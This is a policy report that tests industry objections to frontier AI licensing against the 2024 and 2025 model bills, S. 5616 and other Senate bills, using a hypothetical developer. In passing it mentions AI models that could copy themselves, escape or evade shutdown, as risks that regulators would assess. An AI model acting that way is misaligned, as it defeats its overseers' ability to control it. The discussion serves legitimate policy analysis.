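# Industry objections to frontier AI licensing, tested against narrowly scoped bills

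## What licensing means and what the industry objects to

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, though each bill defines the threshold differently. The idea of licensing comes from older industries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) cites air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a firm typically has to get permission first, report regularly to the government afterwards, and follow safety rules.

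The licensing proposal came before the US Senate in May 2023, and lawmakers, companies and advocates have argued over it since. The most detailed texts are two model bills from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy organisation. The Center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the first, a complete draft that any member of Congress could take up, and the second followed in 2025. The Center meant the permit requirement to apply only to the most advanced AI, but critics dispute that the drafting achieves this. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, described the 2024 bill as governing everything "from weather forecasting to weapons".

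Many standard objections to licensing are aimed at laws that would cover ordinary software developers. Some of these objections lose their force when a bill covers only a handful of models, but others still apply.

### Licensing and the instruments it resembles

Licensing is a legal rule that forbids an act, such as training or releasing a model, until a public body permits it. (The Center for AI Policy's bills call this a "permit".) Anderljung and colleagues contrast licensing, which applies before the act, with ordinary enforcement, which "penalizes non-compliance after the fact". Licensing differs from the other instruments in these debates because the developer may not proceed while waiting for the government's answer.

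| Instrument | What the law asks of the developer | May it proceed while the government has not answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Apply, and wait for permission | No |
| Registration | File its name and some details of the model | Yes, once it has filed |
| Disclosure | Publish test results, known risks or similar information | Yes |
| Audit | Let an outside examiner check its safety measures | Yes, unless the law also makes release wait for a pass |
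| Liability | Pay for harm that its model causes | Yes |
| Stop order | Halt when an agency or court says so | Yes, until the order comes |

Legal scholars make much the same division. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites an article on licensing by Guha and others whose title lists disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing separately.

However, the name a statute gives an instrument does not reliably show how it works. The US Federal Select Agent Program makes laboratories "register" before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins, but registrants must also pass security checks and submit to inspections, and Anderljung and colleagues class the programme with the regimes that require approval at the development stage. A deadline can also change what an instrument is. If a law gives the agency thirty days to decide and treats silence as consent, it is licensing for those thirty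 days, because the developer has to wait. If the agency has not responded by then, the developer may go ahead, and the agency can at most issue stop orders.

Most licences include a stop order, since the regulator can revoke them. At the May 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that issues a licence and "can take it away" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). An objection only to revocation therefore applies to stop orders too, and gives no reason to prefer them to licensing.

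### Narrow in what respect?

Advocates usually call a bill narrow when a threshold of computing power, spending or capability limits it to a few developers or models. The threshold determines who is covered, but a licensing law must also specify which acts need permission, what the applicant must prove, how long the review may last, and who decides.

The measure a licensing law uses to decide who is covered matters as much as where it sets the threshold. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the May 2023 hearing that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing that goes into a model, but that he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that year would instead have required companies developing AI for "high risk" applications to register and obtain a licence,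 according to GeekWire's *Microsoft President Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*. A threshold based on use can cover small firms that one based on computing power would miss, such as a firm with a modest model in a hospital or a power station.

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it, and note that the law could license either the activity or the company. They lean towards covering development as well, because thieves can steal a model before release and developers use models internally long before the public sees them. A development licence is the heavier demand, since developers need government approval before they start the research. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) also proposed licensing data centres. AI that controls critical infrastructure would run only in licensed facilities, whose operators would have to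 build in a second means of human intervention.

What an applicant must prove can vary widely. Altman described specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, leaned towards the Food and Drug Administration's approach, in which the applicant makes a safety case and shows why the benefits outweigh the harms. An official can mark the tests mostly mechanically, but weighing benefits against harms takes judgement, which gives the official far more room to refuse a licence.

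The last two dimensions, timing and who makes the decision, get less attention in the early hearings than they deserve. A review might have a fixed deadline or none. One administrator, an independent commission or an existing department might make the decision, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise of its own is vulnerable to capture by the firms it regulates.

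A bill can be narrow in one respect and broad in another, so limiting the number of companies it covers answers only the objections that depend on coverage. One law might cover five companies but require each to get permission before every training run, prove that no serious harm could follow, and wait without a deadline for one official's decision. Another might cover five hundred companies but require only a short form from each and give an answer within a week. The second law regulates far more companies, but a critic whose concern is delay should still object more to the first.

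### How the companies' positions moved, 2023 to 2025

Altman was the best-known early supporter of licensing. In his opening statement in May 2023, he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted the proposal as "licensing or registration requirements", which is weaker because a law that required only registration would not make OpenAI wait for approval. Altman was plainer under questioning, replying "Yeah. We've been calling for this" when Graham asked whether tools like his should need a licence. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete rules, Altman first proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

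The licence Altman asked for in 2023 was already narrow, at least in who would need one. He said that start-ups, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale should be able to carry on under a different framework, and that the scheme was meant for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time.

Microsoft went about as far. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported in May that the company wanted licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. In September its president, Brad Smith, endorsed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he supported "a licensing regime under an independent oversight body" but said that many important details remained to be worked out.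 His remarks at the hearing, quoted in Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023), leave little doubt that he meant prior approval. He said that nobody may drive without a licence, and that nobody should be able to offer the model or application "until you pass through that gate".

IBM opposed licensing, though its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, wavered at the May hearing. She testified that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she saw no need for a new agency. But when Graham pressed her on whether a company should need a licence to produce such tools, she said, "Some of them potentially, yes." Her later written answers, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), did not include licences among the measures IBM supported: different rules for different risks, disclosure to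 consumers, impact assessments for high-risk systems, federal law in place of state law, and enforcement by existing agencies with technical expertise. IBM rejected licensing explicitly in its policy statement *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, which Inquirer Business and IT-Online both reprinted: "We should not create a licensing regime for AI."

Two years later, Altman and Smith testified before a different Senate committee, under a different majority, and both opposed prior approval. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz asks how harmful it would be to winning the AI race if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answers, "I think that would be disastrous." Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported that he rejected prior approval by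 the government, but left out "heavy-handed". Lima-Strong's own summary strays further from the exchange, saying Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release, which is different from requiring them to get the government's permission.

So Altman condemned a process that the question had already described as heavy-handed. He did not address the narrower licence he had proposed, and at the same hearing he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense. His explanation covered training data, chips and infrastructure, but only two of his points bear on licensing. He worried about "standards being set too early", and he claimed that if rules hold American firms back, customers will buy a better product from somebody else.

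Smith's reversal seems clearer than Altman's. He agreed with Altman and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", because they would slow innovation. This is hard to reconcile with the approval requirement he supported in 2023, although "these" might refer only to the kind of process Cruz had in mind. Neither man explained in that exchange what had changed since his earlier testimony.

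### The objections, and who makes them

Seven objections recur.

- A licensing law would reach far more developers than the few whose models could do serious harm.
- The cost of compliance would fall hardest on start-ups and on developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), and so would protect the largest firms.
- The agency would have so much discretion that it could block or burden any project it disliked.
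- Waiting for an answer would slow useful research and products.
- Foreign rivals, China above all, would gain ground while American firms waited.
- Nobody can yet measure the safety of a model well enough to say which ones deserve a licence.
- Disclosure, audits, liability and the powers of existing agencies would do the job at a lower cost.

Companies raised most of these objections in the statements above. IBM argued for regulating uses and relying on existing agencies, and its policy statement called licensing "a serious blow to open innovation" that risked regulatory capture. Smith raised the concern about delay, and Altman raised foreign competition and the danger of fixing standards too soon. No company in those statements objected to the agency's discretion. Reason made that objection most fully, arguing that under the 2024 model bill the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to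 permits and halt research if a permitted model "proves too competent".

A company, or a trade association that speaks for its members, knows its own costs and has money at stake. These financial interests differ, since an established developer may profit from a licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford, a fear Fortune noted when Microsoft came out in favour of licensing. A magazine or think tank may raise the same objections with no product to sell, but it can only guess what compliance would cost a company. Neither kind of speaker can settle whether an objection is sound, and some of the worries come from supporters of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules might become fixed while the science is immature and that regulation can entrench incumbents. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate.

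### Testing an objection

This report tests each objection by listing its premises and checking each one against the relevant clause of the bill. The objection fails if any premise is false. Some premises, such as those about how close foreign competitors are, don't depend on the bill's text, so the evidence for them has to come from events.

This report gives each objection one of three verdicts. An objection fails if narrow scope makes one of its premises false. It depends on drafting if narrow scope does not do this but another clause could. It holds if it applies to any prior-approval requirement, however well drafted.

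Hairdressing licences show how narrowing a rule can answer an objection to it. American states require people to complete a set amount of training and pass an examination before they cut hair for pay. One complaint is that the rule is too broad, because it covers a great many people and most of them could do little harm without a licence. That seems fair for people who only use scissors. If the licence were required only for people who apply caustic straighteners and bleach, the objection would fail, because it would no longer be true that most of the people covered could do little harm.

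Another complaint is that licensing shelters established salons from competition. This assumes that working hairdressers sit on the board that sets the training hours, and that the law lets the board raise them. Limiting the licence to bleaching changes neither of these things, and incumbents could keep newcomers out of the bleaching trade just as well. The objection depends on how the law is drafted, because a clause that fixed the hours in statute, or gave the board seats to outsiders, would remove one of its premises.

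The industry also objects to delay, and this objection holds. The applicant must wait for a licence, and in this case the wait costs a trainee's wages. A deadline would shorten the wait, but a law that removed it entirely would turn the licence into registration.

The first complaint, that licensing mostly covers things that could do little harm, doesn't hold against drug approval. Approval covers every new medicine, but nobody could safely assume before the trials that most of them would do little harm if sold untested. The complaint about delay applies to drug approval as it does to hairdressing licences, and the harm is far greater because sick people go without a medicine that works while the agency reviews the application. Most governments require approval anyway. A valid objection identifies a real drawback, but the benefits of licensing may still outweigh it.

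## The licensing bills and how they would work

The Center for AI Policy's two model bills would both require licensing. The 2024 bill requires developers to get permission at four points in a model's life, while the Center's summary of the 2025 bill mentions permission only for release. The bills senators have introduced don't go as far. One lets officials forbid a release but doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for their decision. Another requires developers to take part in government testing but doesn't set a standard that models must meet.

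A hypothetical company, Aldgate, illustrates the differences. It plans to train a general-purpose model that should match the best on the market, using 10^27 FLOP at a cost of $1.5 billion. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's size and cost.) Aldgate will run the model in its own data centre, sell access to the public and release an improved version every four months.

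### Four permits under the 2024 bill

This description of the 2024 bill's clauses relies on *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi's section-by-section review from when the bill came out.

The bill sorts AI systems into tiers with different duties, so Aldgate must first work out which tier its model belongs in. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP initially count as low-concern and have no duties. Aldgate's model will use a thousand times that much, but computing power alone would only make it medium-concern, which would require Aldgate to register its training plan and test the model every month. The model's expected abilities put it in the high-concern tier, which requires a permit. That tier covers any system with a capability that could pose major security risks, and any system "at or very near the frontier of AI development".

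Defining a tier by capability creates a timing problem, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Aldgate is aiming for the frontier, so it should apply for a permit before it starts training. A developer with more modest aims would register as medium-concern, but its model could move into the high-concern tier during training. This happens if the model scores 80% on any of the bill's listed benchmarks in a monthly test. The developer would then have to report the result and stop training until it got a permit.

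Aldgate's first application is for its data centre. A hardware permit covers one particular collection of machines, and the agency judges how well Aldgate would check its customers' identities, keep out hackers and prevent physical theft. If Aldgate later adds substantially to the machines, it has to apply again. Jules Robins, whose comments on the bill thezvi published, pointed out that a developer might avoid this requirement by training a frontier model across many scattered computers, without ever assembling a stock of specialised hardware. Thezvi took this seriously but expected such training to be inefficient and hard to scale for some time.

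The training permit requires the most from Aldgate, because the company has to describe a model it hasn't built. Aldgate must specify the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have and explain why they would be safe. It must also offer a theory that predicts how those capabilities will develop, and say what its staff will do if the predictions turn out wrong, up to halting the run. The application also needs a maximum budget of computing power, a schedule, precautions against the model escaping during training, and a plan for who in the company and in government will learn what as the run goes on.

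The permit then covers only the system that Aldgate described. Adding a feature not in the application requires a new permit, but the bill leaves "feature" unclear. thezvi asked Google's Gemini model, whose speculative answer was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might count, while making a model faster or more efficient would not. thezvi thought speed and efficiency mattered more for safety. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of how an agency would read the statute, but the word is plainly loose enough to cause arguments.

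After training, Aldgate has a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns. Anyone who copies the file has the model, so the bill requires a separate permit to possess it. The agency considers how Aldgate would prevent theft, identify its customers, and limit access to people who hold their own permits. It also considers how dangerous the weights would be if someone misused them. The permit covers only that set of weights.

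The last permit, for deployment, covers the final version of the model and a specific set of users. Aldgate must offer evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", which means roughly that it will keep doing what its developers intend under any plausible conditions. Aldgate also needs plans to trace the model's use, monitor it and shut it down. The agency weighs whether the model could help people make biological weapons or hack computer systems, whether it could survive and spread on its own, and whether it could speed up AI research. Aldgate must also plan how to prevent people from using the model in places that lack adequate AI safety laws. thezvi objected that a company with adequate precautions should be able to serve users anywhere.

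### Review, updates and penalties in the 2024 bill

A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would handle all four applications. The President would appoint its head, with Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer within the previous three years. A panel of three, drawn at random from human officials the bill calls "AI Judges", would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel could approve or refuse the application, attach conditions or request revisions.

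It has 60 days to do so, though thezvi noticed that the drafters allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to decide in time. He describes no clause that grants approval automatically when the deadline passes, so Aldgate would seem to have to wait if the panel were late. This is licensing, and critics of the bill saw it that way too. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

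A panel has up to 60 days to decide each application, and Aldgate has to file four. It might be able to file for the hardware, the training and the weights together, but it can't file for deployment until it has the final version of the model. So even if every panel met its deadline, Aldgate could wait up to 60 days before training and another 60 before release. If the agency took the applications one at a time, the total could reach 240 days.

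When Aldgate later improves the model, it needs a new possession permit for the new weights, and a new deployment permit if the model or its user base changes substantially. The bill has a fast-track form of less than two pages, but its examples are specialised systems such as weather forecasting, and a small update to a general-purpose model may not qualify. thezvi understood why the drafters wanted to review every change, but he questioned whether a government agency would readily approve trivial updates and still examine risky ones closely.

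The re-application clause is probably the most burdensome in the bill for a company that releases a new version every four months, because a 60-day review could take up half the time between versions. Narrowing the bill to fewer developers would not reduce this burden, which depends on how often Aldgate changes its model. Better drafting could reduce it, for example by listing the changes that need no new permit.

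Some models might never get a permit. The agency would have 12 months from the bill's passage to define "extremely high-concern" systems, and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them. The drafters told it to consider whether developers have mathematical proofs that such a system is robustly aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to replicate itself or to help with weapons of mass destruction. thezvi thought that, without a breakthrough in methods, no system dangerous enough for this class could meet these tests. The class would then amount to a ban for now, and he complained that the drafters had not defined which systems it covers. If the agency used all the time allowed, a model could be in the class for 18 months before its developer knew what it had to prove.

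Training a model after being refused a permit is a felony, as is knowingly breaking a permit's conditions or lying on an application. thezvi gives the sentence for these felonies as 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison plus fines. A company that expects a refusal might therefore do better not to apply, and thezvi disliked this incentive. It looks like a drafting mistake and would be easy to fix.

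The 2024 bill also exempts existing systems and requires the agency to review its thresholds for the high-concern tier every year. Officials must correct a threshold that is inadequate, but the bill doesn't require them to remove one that has become unnecessary. As models improve and systems once at the frontier become ordinary, this omission matters more to Aldgate's competitors than to Aldgate. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post named after the bill, quoted a report that the draft had no congressional sponsors when the Center released it.

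### Auditors and a deployment permit in the 2025 bill

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a second model bill, which exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications. Aldgate is spending $1.5 billion on a general-purpose model, so the bill applies to it. A rival that built an equally capable model for $900 million would be exempt.

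Before Aldgate can release the model, an independent auditor must evaluate it and certify that sufficient safeguards exist to prevent catastrophic outcomes. Aldgate then applies to the Frontier AI Administration, a new federal office, for a deployment permit. The office reviews the audit and may require further safeguards before it issues the permit. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, described this as "putting a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems".

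This is still licensing because the federal office makes its own decision on the permit. Aldgate needs the auditor's certificate before release, but the certificate doesn't entitle it to a permit, and the office can demand more. If the law had allowed release as soon as the auditor signed, the power to refuse would belong to the private auditor, and the government would only supervise auditors.

The Center for AI Policy's announcement gives no deadline for the office's review and no penalties. It also doesn't specify who chooses and pays the auditor, or what happens when Aldgate updates the model. The audit would take time as well. If the auditor could work alongside Aldgate's engineers in the last weeks of training, the audit might add little to the wait, but if the auditor had to start with the finished model, Aldgate would wait for two reviews in a row.

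### What changed between the two model bills

The clearest change is in coverage. In 2024 a developer had to compare its model with a set of tiers, some of them defined by capabilities it couldn't yet measure. Green-Lowe had defended that bill as "narrowly targeted rules" in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, but readers had to trust the agency to keep it narrow. The 2025 exemption of $1 billion is much easier to check, because a developer can look at its accounts. It seems to answer two of the industry's complaints, that licensing would reach too many developers and that its costs would fall hardest on start-ups. The example of the $900 million rival shows the drawback of the Center's choice, which is that spending is only a rough guide to danger.

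The auditors address a different worry, that the regulator would lack expertise of its own. Under the 2025 bill, specialists examine the model first, so the office need not do all the technical work itself. But the auditors would use the same immature tests as everyone else, so the change does little about the shortage of good measurements. The office also keeps its discretion, and could demand more safeguards from Aldgate even if Aldgate had completely satisfied its auditor.

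The 2025 announcement mentions no permit for training or for possessing weights. It lists minimum standards for data centres' physical security, cybersecurity and customer identification, whereas the 2024 bill required a hardware permit. If only deployment needs a permit, Aldgate can start training without one, and the objection about delay applies only to the wait for permission to release. That would be a large concession, because a deployment permit comes too late to prevent theft before release or to govern a developer's internal use, the two reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for licensing development too. The data-centre security standards would help with theft but not with internal use.

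No change of this kind could answer the objection about foreign rivals, since Aldgate still has to wait for permission and a company in China doesn't. The new design also doesn't show that lighter measures would fail. The Center didn't present the changes as concessions to industry, and the link between each change and an objection is an inference from the contents of the two bills.

*Model Legislation* (2025) called the Center's 2025 bill "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. The Center offered to help congressional offices that wanted a compromise or wanted to split off a small part of the bill, and did not insist on having its name on the result. Green-Lowe wrote in an appeal for donations that the Center would have to shut down unless it found more funding within 30 days.

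### A power to prohibit: S. 5616

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. His co-sponsors were Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide for "robust oversight of frontier AI systems".

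The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and accessible to users in the United States, if they are general-purpose or designed for areas such as biology, chemistry or cyber capabilities. Training Aldgate's model takes ten times that number of operations. Aldgate can train it without permission, but must follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. It must also report its data centre if the machines there can perform 10^20 operations a second.

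When the model is ready, Aldgate must run an evaluation designed by a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. It sends the results to the office with written notice that it wants to deploy. The Under Secretary who runs the office may then open a review but doesn't have to. A review must end within 90 days after the office accepts the notice, and the Under Secretary has five more days to tell Aldgate the result. If the model poses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that Aldgate hasn't sufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary may prohibit its deployment.

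Those are the only grounds for a prohibition. If Aldgate's model turned out to be good at evading shutdown but no more useful to a weapon-maker or a hacker than existing tools, the 2024 model bill would count the ability to evade shutdown heavily against a deployment permit. S. 5616 would not let the Under Secretary prohibit the model for that ability, or even require Aldgate to test for it in the official evaluation. The Senate bill therefore limits what applicants must prove as well as who has to apply.

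It is harder to tell whether S. 5616 is a licensing bill than its reputation suggests. Its enforcement section forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, but no clause expressly forbids deployment during a review. Read literally, the bill isn't licensing, because Aldgate could run the evaluation, send the required notice on Monday and open the model to customers on Tuesday, and the government could then only order it to stop.

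However, some of the bill's wording suggests that the drafters expected developers to wait before deploying. It calls the process "pre-deployment review" and refers throughout to a person "seeking to deploy" a model. The bill also allows the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines for the evaluation and notice duties by regulation, without going back to Congress. If the Secretary required notice 95 days before release, the bill would become a licensing law for those 95 days, with silence counting as consent.

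A cautious company would probably wait anyway. "Deploy" includes providing access to a model, so Aldgate might have to cut off paying customers if the government prohibited the model after launch. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carries up to 10 years in prison, and breaches of the bill or its regulations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer that publishes its weights has less reason to wait, because no later prohibition can undo the release. The lack of a waiting period therefore weakens the government's power most for these releases.

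Once the Under Secretary has prohibited a model, Aldgate does need permission. It can request another review, which the office must finish within 90 days, and it can ask the Secretary to reconsider, which takes up to 90 more. A company that used every step in turn could spend 280 days on one model, including five days for each notice of results. The 280 days start only when the office accepts the original notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it.

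S. 5616 avoids one drawback of the model bills by placing the office inside an existing department. thezvi had shown the 2024 model bill to someone with government experience, whose one big objection was that an existing agency could handle the administrative burden better than a new one. The Senate bill authorises $50 million for the office and lets it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, but it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

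### Testing and access without a permit

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licences in 2023, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, requires developers to take part in an evaluation programme instead. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and sets up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. A developer may not deploy a covered system unless it takes part in the programme and supplies the materials the department requests. A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

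Aldgate would have to let the government test its model, but the model would not have to pass. Officials do not decide whether to allow the release, so the requirement is a compulsory audit with a ban on those who refuse it, and falls outside the definition of licensing. The department could still delay the release by repeatedly asking for more material, because Aldgate could not lawfully release the model until it had supplied it. A time limit on requests would remove most of that power.

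A legislative framework from Sen. Blackburn's office also includes a programme with the same name and in the same department as the one in the original bill. It would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control.

Senator Mark Warner's 2026 Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would require developers to give access to a model 45 days before release. This is not licensing by itself, because Aldgate could release the model after 45 days whatever the testers had found. If officials could also refuse the release during that period, the requirement would be licensing with a short deadline. Companies would lose 45 days in either case, but those worried about officials' discretion would have much more to fear from a power to refuse. The FRONTIER Act relies on emergency orders instead of prior approval (Rep. Trahan's office,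 2026).

| Bill | Threshold | Act needing permission | Who decides | Review period | Main penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | A capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities near the frontier | Using the hardware, training, possessing weights, deploying | Panel of three at a new agency | 60 days for each application | 10 to 25 years in prison for training after a refusal | Model text, with no sponsor at publication |
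| 2025 model bill | $1 billion spent on training a general-purpose system | Deploying | Frontier AI Administration, after an independent audit | None given in the Center's announcement | None given in the Center's announcement | Model text |
| S. 5616 (2024) | 10^26 operations | None expressly, but officials may prohibit deployment | Under Secretary of Commerce | 90 days, if there is a review | Up to 10 years in prison for deploying a prohibited model; fines of up to $1 million a day | Lapsed in January 2025 |
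| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | None, but a developer must join government testing before deploying | No decision on release; the Department of Energy runs the tests | None | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner bills belong to the Congress that ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, as Romney's did, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

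## Does a narrow bill reach ordinary AI developers?

The objection that licensing would reach ordinary developers rests on three claims: that a permit rule would cover a great deal of harmless software, that nobody can draw a good line between dangerous models and the rest, and that coverage will spread after the law passes. Against a broad bill, the first claim is enough. A narrow bill may cover very little at first, so its critics must show that the line is in the wrong place or that coverage will expand.

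A badly chosen threshold can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones, but only the first error supports the industry's case. A threshold that will soon miss dangerous models makes the law too weak, which is a serious problem for people who want licensing but gives start-ups no reason to fear the law.

### The tiers of the 2024 bill

Under the 2024 model bill, a developer's duties begin at 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.5 million at the price Aldgate pays for computing power. A student project would not come near that threshold, but a well-funded start-up or a group of universities could cross it. thezvi thought the drafters should have set it higher.

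A developer above the threshold must register a training plan stating who is training the model, where (including any cloud service), for what purpose, and the maximum computing power to be used. The bill also calls for the model's final benchmark scores at this stage, which thezvi found odd because there is no model to test yet. Neither registration nor the monthly testing is licensing, because the developer can start as soon as it has filed. The Reason article's claim that "Companies must get permits before developing software" is therefore wrong for both lower tiers.

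Registration would also give the government a more reliable count of the models above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Any such count is now partly guesswork because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. A register would cover most of these models, and Congress could use it to judge whether the thresholds were sensible.

The monthly tests are how an ordinary developer could end up needing a permit. A score of 80% on a single listed benchmark is enough, even if the model is mediocre at everything else. A company whose model stands at 78% in the fourth month of training has a strong reason to stop improving it, or to make it look worse than it is. The drafters foresaw the second temptation and made it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny. thezvi wanted it to be a felony, since he saw no difference from lying on an application. (Whether a high score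 on these benchmarks has much to do with danger is a separate question, about measurement.)

One clause of the 2024 bill applies to people who don't train AI models. Reason's article describes a registry of high-performance AI hardware, under which anyone who buys, sells, gives away or transports a single covered chip without the right form commits a crime. thezvi liked the idea of tracking hardware but asked what would count as high-performance. If the definition included the chips in a hospital's or film studio's servers, thousands of organisations outside the bill's tiers would have to file the form. Filing a form isn't licensing, but critics who say the bill is broader than its tiers have a point here.

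The 2025 bill is much narrower on hardware. Green-Lowe described a reporting duty for wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and security requirements for the largest data centres. State bills also differ in how far along the supply chain they extend. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 put duties only on model developers. California's earlier SB 1047, which never became law, would also have put them on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

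### The dispute over weather forecasting

In the Reason article, Neil Chilson names weather forecasting as one end of the range of systems that the agency would govern. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the magazine that the 2024 bill does not broadly regulate benign systems such as weather models and "explicitly exempts them". The clauses that thezvi describes don't fully support either claim.

The bill mentions weather forecasting in the clause that creates a fast-track form of under two pages. The clause also lists self-driving cars, navigation systems, recommendation engines, fraud detection, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. thezvi summed up the principle as an exemption for specialised systems, but the clause only gives developers of the listed systems a shorter application and relief from the application fee.

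A short permit form differs from an exemption, which requires no form. A developer that uses the short form still has to request a permit and wait for it, and it could face prosecution if it skipped the form or filled it in dishonestly.

But the form matters only to a developer that needs a permit, and the developer of a weather model rarely would. Even above 10^24 FLOP, a model that produces only wind speeds and temperatures could hardly score 80% on a benchmark of written questions. It would need a permit only if it had a dangerous capability, or capabilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development".

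That last phrase gives Chilson's reading some support. It seems to mean the frontier of AI in general, so a sensible official would not apply it to a weather model just for being the best in the world at forecasting, but an official could argue that it applies. The drafters also put weather forecasting on a list for systems that would otherwise go through a full permit review, so they could apparently imagine a weather model that needed a permit.

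Chilson is right that the bill contains no outright exemption for weather models, but his article would lead most readers to believe that forecasters must wait for permission, and they mostly wouldn't have to. Green-Lowe describes the bill's practical effect more accurately than its text. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) probably weakened his case for "narrowly targeted rules", since it had called the same bill "sweeping model legislation".

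A sentence stating that systems on the list need no permit could have prevented the argument. California's SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, offers another approach. In one version of the bill, the developer determines before training whether its model qualifies for a "limited duty exemption". *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that a developer claiming the exemption must send its reasoning to a new state office. A weather service could file its paperwork and start training the same day.

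The drawback is that officials would discover a false claim only afterwards. This hardly matters for weather models but might for image generators, which thezvi doubted belonged on the fast-track list. More broadly, he criticized the list for sorting systems by their use, when the danger comes from what they can do.

### Five developers under the two bills

The table applies both model bills to five invented developers. Aldgate is the frontier developer. At its prices, the university spends about $15,000 on its final training run, the weather service $150,000 and the mid-sized company $75 million.

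| Developer | Training | 2024 model bill | 2025 model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| University that trains a small language model for research | 10^22 FLOP | No duties | Exempt |
| Start-up that adapts an open-weight model to read contracts | 10^21 FLOP of further training | No duties, unless the original model is high-concern | Exempt |
| National weather service | 10^23 FLOP | No duties | Exempt |
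| Company with a mid-sized general model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Register and test monthly; permits if the model reaches 80% on a listed benchmark | Exempt |
| Aldgate | 10^27 FLOP | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Audit, then a permit to deploy |

Critics of licensing usually cite developers like the university and the weather service, but neither bill would require anything of them. The university would have to grow a hundredfold, and the weather service tenfold, to reach even the registration tier.

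The start-up's position under the 2024 bill is less secure because it depends on somebody else's model. The 10^24 threshold refers to the "final training run". If that means the start-up's own brief run, the adapted model counts as low-concern, however capable the original was. But the penalty for using or improving a frontier model without a permit applies regardless of the size of the company or the run, so a five-person firm that fine-tuned a high-concern model would seem to need a permit. thezvi guessed that the fast track might mostly be meant for small jobs, such as adapting a large model to recommend products. If so, the clause is oddly drafted, since it lists uses and includes nothing about how little the applicant has changed the model.

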